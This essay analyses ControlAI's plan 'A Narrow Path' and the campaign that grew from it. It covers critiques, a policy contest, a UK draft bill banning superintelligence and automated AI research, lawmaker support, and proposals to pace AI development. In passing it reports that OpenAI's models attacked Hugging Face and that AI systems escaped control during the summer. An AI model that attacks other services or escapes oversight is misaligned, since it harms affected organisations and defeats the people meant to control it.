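The reader concluded that about half the claims held up, which seemed normal for advocacy but below the forum's usual standard. One reply pointed out that a missing reference does not prove that a writer is careless about the truth. Another objected to the second claim, which the reader had accepted, on the grounds that the essay's author wrote in a personal capacity and both sources use cautious phrases such as "could arrive". If that objection is right, only one of the four claims has good support.

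The check covered only the introduction and tested the evidence for its claims, not whether they were true. The reader thought the first claim was probably true and the third might be. Later statements about the problem and its solution also had no references, which the reader was willing to forgive if the body of the plan supplied them.

The two failures matter more for some parts of the argument than others. The best-supported claim is about the danger, which is the plan's premise. The weakest claims are about how feasible superintelligence is, which a government needs to know to judge whether the prohibitions are urgent. An IQ test of a 2023 chatbot is poor evidence of feasibility. ControlAI could make a better case today by citing the companies' own reports of how much research their models do. Even the fourth claim needs some care, because the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak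 had spoken of losing control of AI only in "the most unlikely but extreme cases".

### Scarce comment, and a contest to find faults

Outside the forums, few people have commented on the plan by name. Wood's public discussion and the podcast interviews with Miotti reached audiences already interested in the subject. Journalists have written about ControlAI's campaign instead. Ahmed's Fortune column, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026), and the Out-Law News report on ControlAI's bill both describe the campaign without mentioning the plan. Academics and officials have commented on the plan even less.

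The plan received its closest scrutiny in June 2025, when Apart Research, which runs short research competitions on AI safety, held a "ControlAI Policy Sprint". Entrants searched the plan for weaknesses as an opponent would. The analysis of how the treaty might fail in China came from this contest.

In an entry preserved on Longterm Wiki, Gideon Giftson corrected definitions that seemed vague, tested each of the six policies of Phase 0, and concluded that states needed stronger incentives to sign the treaty. Giftson also criticised the plan for not preparing for black-swan events, which are rare, severe and unpredicted. A reviewer called the analysis thoughtful and singled out the lack of incentives to join the treaty described in Phase 0.

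Giftson submitted the entry a day after the sprint's listed date, so it cannot have involved much new research. But its point about incentives deserves to be taken seriously, because the China analysis reached the same conclusion by a different route, from the interests of Chinese officials and companies. A state would accept burdensome restrictions in Phase 0, but GUARD, the main benefit on offer, would not arrive until Phase 1.

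Giftson also conceded that the proposed changes would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence, but said they would put the world "on track to even tackle such a system" if someone built one. ControlAI would probably reject this weaker aim, because its plan assumes that nobody could control a superintelligence once it existed.

ControlAI's later documents do define some terms more exactly. Nothing published about the contest shows that its entries caused this.

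### From a plan to a campaign

ControlAI says it began briefing lawmakers in November 2024, a month after it published the plan. In 2025 it followed with its Direct Institutional Plan, which it describes as having two steps. Campaigners first design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then inform everyone involved in the democratic process, including civil servants and journalists, and ask them to take a position. Anyone can carry out these steps without joining ControlAI.

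In an essay on the campaign's design, ControlAI says the Direct Institutional Plan "applies the principles outlined in our book A Narrow Path". It argues that a good plan must address the whole problem, operate in public, become more effective as more people join, and work through democratic institutions. ControlAI thinks most rival approaches fail at least one of these tests. For example, it says that organisations that evaluate AI for dangerous behaviour hope a government or company will act on the results, but cannot make them do so. It also says that donors who place trusted people in influential jobs soon run out of such jobs, and their allies end up competing for the same positions.

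The essay also accuses AI insiders of playing down the danger in public. One of its examples is the criticism posted on LessWrong when the Future of Life Institute published its open letter on AI risks. Readers had first debated *A Narrow Path* on LessWrong, and ControlAI now treated the site as an example of the secrecy it wanted to end.

By ControlAI's own standard, its campaign succeeds if countries pass laws against superintelligence and then enforce an international agreement. That standard is difficult to meet. Briefing elected representatives can produce these laws in democracies, but is much less likely to do so in China, where lawmakers do not decide such questions independently of the Communist Party. Without China, the agreement would leave out one of the two countries most likely to build superintelligence. The campaign therefore also leaves the hardest step to others, here the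 diplomats of the countries it persuades.

### What survived from the original

ControlAI condensed the plan's national rules into a brief for lawmakers in any country, with a version for Britain, and later wrote a full bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The table compares the plan with the 2025 British brief and the May 2026 draft of the bill.

| Subject | Plan, 2024 | Brief, 2025 | Draft bill, 2026 |
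|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Banned | Banned | A crime to develop, deploy or operate |
| AIs improving AIs | Banned where a found system has a major role | Banned in broader words | A crime to pursue automated AI research in which people have not approved each material stage in advance |
| Breakout | Banned | Banned | No separate ban; developers must take precautions against improving an AI's hacking ability |
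| Unbounded AI | Safety justification before deployment | Safety case before development or deployment | No safety case; the government prescribes precautions |
| Licences | Training, compute and applications | The same three | None; compute providers register their customers |
| Treaty | Part of Phase 0 | Absent | The government must seek one |

The ban on AIs improving AIs has survived in every version, though its scope has changed each time. In ControlAI's briefs, the wording for every country is that AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems". The qualification about a "major role" is gone, and the ban now covers all AI systems, though it applies "particularly" to found systems, which people did not write directly. Taken literally, this would forbid an assistant from correcting a typing error in another model's training code, which the 2024 plan expressly allowed. A short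 brief has little room for definitions, so ControlAI may not have meant to widen the ban. But a legislator who read only the brief would have good reason to think the ban unworkable.

The bill supplies the missing definitions and sets severe penalties. Someone who intentionally pursues automated AI research could go to prison for life, the same maximum as for building a superintelligence. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, that is £2 billion, and the court could add up to about £2.7 million a day if the offence continued. The maximum would be £18 million for any company with a turnover below £180 million, so a start-up could be fined several times its annual income.

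Penalties this heavy make the uncertain terms more important. A manager might not know whether an agent that chose some of its own methods had acted with "material autonomy", and could go to prison for judging wrongly. The draft softens this somewhat by requiring judges to consider the offender's role and any steps taken to limit the risk. But it also holds people liable even if they were only partly responsible, unless they can show that they did not intend to take part and could not reasonably have known. A legislature could reasonably keep the life sentence for superintelligence and set a much lower one for automated research until courts had settled what the terms mean.

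The definition of superintelligence has narrowed as well. The 2024 plan applied to AI that outperforms people across a general range of tasks. The bill covers an AI that could seriously damage British security by overcoming or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. An AI that did every office job better than people, but could not defeat or evade any of these bodies, would meet only the first definition. The absolute ban would therefore start to apply later, and the bill would rely more on its rules for earlier stages.

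These rules replace the licences. The government would designate the main suppliers of compute, who would have to record each customer's identity, how much compute the customer used and, where known, what it was for. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report customers it suspected of breaking the law. But a company could use far more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model without asking permission, as long as it took the required precautions and did not work towards superintelligence or an automated researcher.

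The duty to justify safety has also partly moved from companies to the government. Under the 2024 plan, a company had to argue that its system stayed within stated limits. Under the bill, a minister must explain to Parliament how AI training could lead to dangerous skills and why the prescribed precautions should prevent this, and must review that explanation at least every six months. Companies are therefore not asked for proofs that nobody can yet produce, but a model could be legal without anyone having shown that it was safe.

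### Who supports the campaign

ControlAI's British pilot gained the public support of more than 20 parliamentarians in under three months, more than one in three of those it had briefed. The total passed 100 in December 2025, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. An outside analysis, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, counted 125 supporters on 5 May 2026 and noted that ControlAI had relied almost entirely on contacting people it did not know. By late August, the home page of ControlAI's campaign, *Superintelligent AI*, claimed the support of more than 125 British and more than 30 Canadian lawmakers, and said ControlAI had briefed more than 400 across Britain, Canada, Germany and the US.

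The British total therefore barely moved over the summer, although OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. ControlAI rounds its published figures, which may hide some growth, and much of its recent work has been abroad. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), signed by the group's founder, describes a rapid expansion in Canada and Germany early in the year.

Of the 125 supporters in May, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. About 46 were therefore MPs, or 7% of the 650 in the Commons. The other 32 belonged to the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and could not vote on a bill at Westminster. This is impressive support for a small group, but far from a majority.

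The supporters have also signed something much milder than *A Narrow Path*. In the British version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, they agree that superintelligence would compromise national and global security and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. They do not ask for a ban on superintelligence or on AIs improving AIs, so a lawmaker could sign the statement and still vote against every policy in Phase 0. Signatories of the Canadian version go further and ask Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence. One MP signed it on behalf of all Bloc Québécois MPs.

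The campaign has a wide range of supporters. Luciana Berger, for example, who leads it in the House of Lords, told Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, but also "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI. The two aims are compatible if the investment goes to limited systems, though a government might still find it easier to invest than to pass the guardrails.

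According to Andrea, the campaign also led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where Miotti, Leahy and MIRI's Malo Bourgon testified. The debates and hearings took place, but the claim that the campaign led to them is ControlAI's own. Other people were also warning lawmakers about AI at the time, and it is hard to know how many of these events would have happened anyway.

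### The bills

ControlAI wrote its British bill with the help of the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, and presented a draft to the prime minister's office. Alex Sobel introduced the bill as a private member's bill on 8 September 2026, telling MPs that superintelligence would be "an entity in its own right" and could not serve as a tool. Such bills rarely become law without government support. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported the same day that the government did not consider a ban the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower action on national security risks.

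The bill may still be useful to ControlAI. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that members often propose such bills to raise awareness, which the Direct Institutional Plan also sets out to do. Sobel had already worked with ControlAI on an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties supported the amendment, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Such a narrow power is closer to what the government says it might accept, and it would not restrict AI research methods.

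In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in late September. Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and regulate models trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The department would adjust that threshold every year, and the plan's compute thresholds would need the same adjustment.

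The Sanders and Casar bill's resemblance to *A Narrow Path* is not evidence of influence, since the EU was already using the same threshold and ideas about AI self-improvement are far older than ControlAI. ControlAI has drafted a bill for the US and says it works with legislators in other countries, but published accounts of the Sanders and Casar bill do not credit ControlAI with helping to draft it.

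The bill also faces a hostile president. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". The Standard reports that one of his executive orders rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, which would exclude a central part of the 2024 plan. Both versions of the bill went to committees, and neither has become law.

### Pacing and banning

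In July 2026 the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for tools to slow automated AI development. Slowing development has won support that the ban has not. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'* quotes a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea of giving the government a mechanism to slow the industry. The Post connected their endorsement to the speed of progress and to incidents that summer in which AI systems escaped control. It did not mention ControlAI, and there is no published evidence that the plan influenced either the letter or the companies.

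A pacing rule controls how fast AI improves, while the ban on AIs improving AIs controls who or what does the improving. Suppose one company gives most of its research to AI agents, but its models improve no faster than before. Another company uses no AI in its research, and its scientists discover a method that doubles the speed of progress. The ban would stop only the first company, and a pacing rule would stop only the second.

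The ban would apply from the first day, whereas a tool for pacing AI development has no effect until someone decides to use it against a profitable industry. Companies can support pacing more easily because it lets them keep their agents for now, and if the government does step in, their competitors have to slow down too.

Pacing would serve one of the plan's reasons for the ban, keeping the loop slow enough for people to supervise. Whether it could also provide the 20 years depends on how close superintelligence is. In 2024 Miotti thought it might arrive in three to 15 years. To stretch 15 years into 20, a regulator would have to hold progress to three-quarters of its natural speed, which is a modest restriction. To stretch three years into 20, the regulator would have to hold progress to 15%, which companies would probably resist almost as strongly as a ban.

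The Sanders and Casar bill combines the two approaches. Its pause on advanced development would end once the new department had enough staff and had issued its safety rules, but its ban on superintelligence would remain. During the pause, companies could not train or modify the models the bill covers, whether people or AI agents did the work. The pause would be stricter than the 2024 plan, which would have let human researchers continue under licence.
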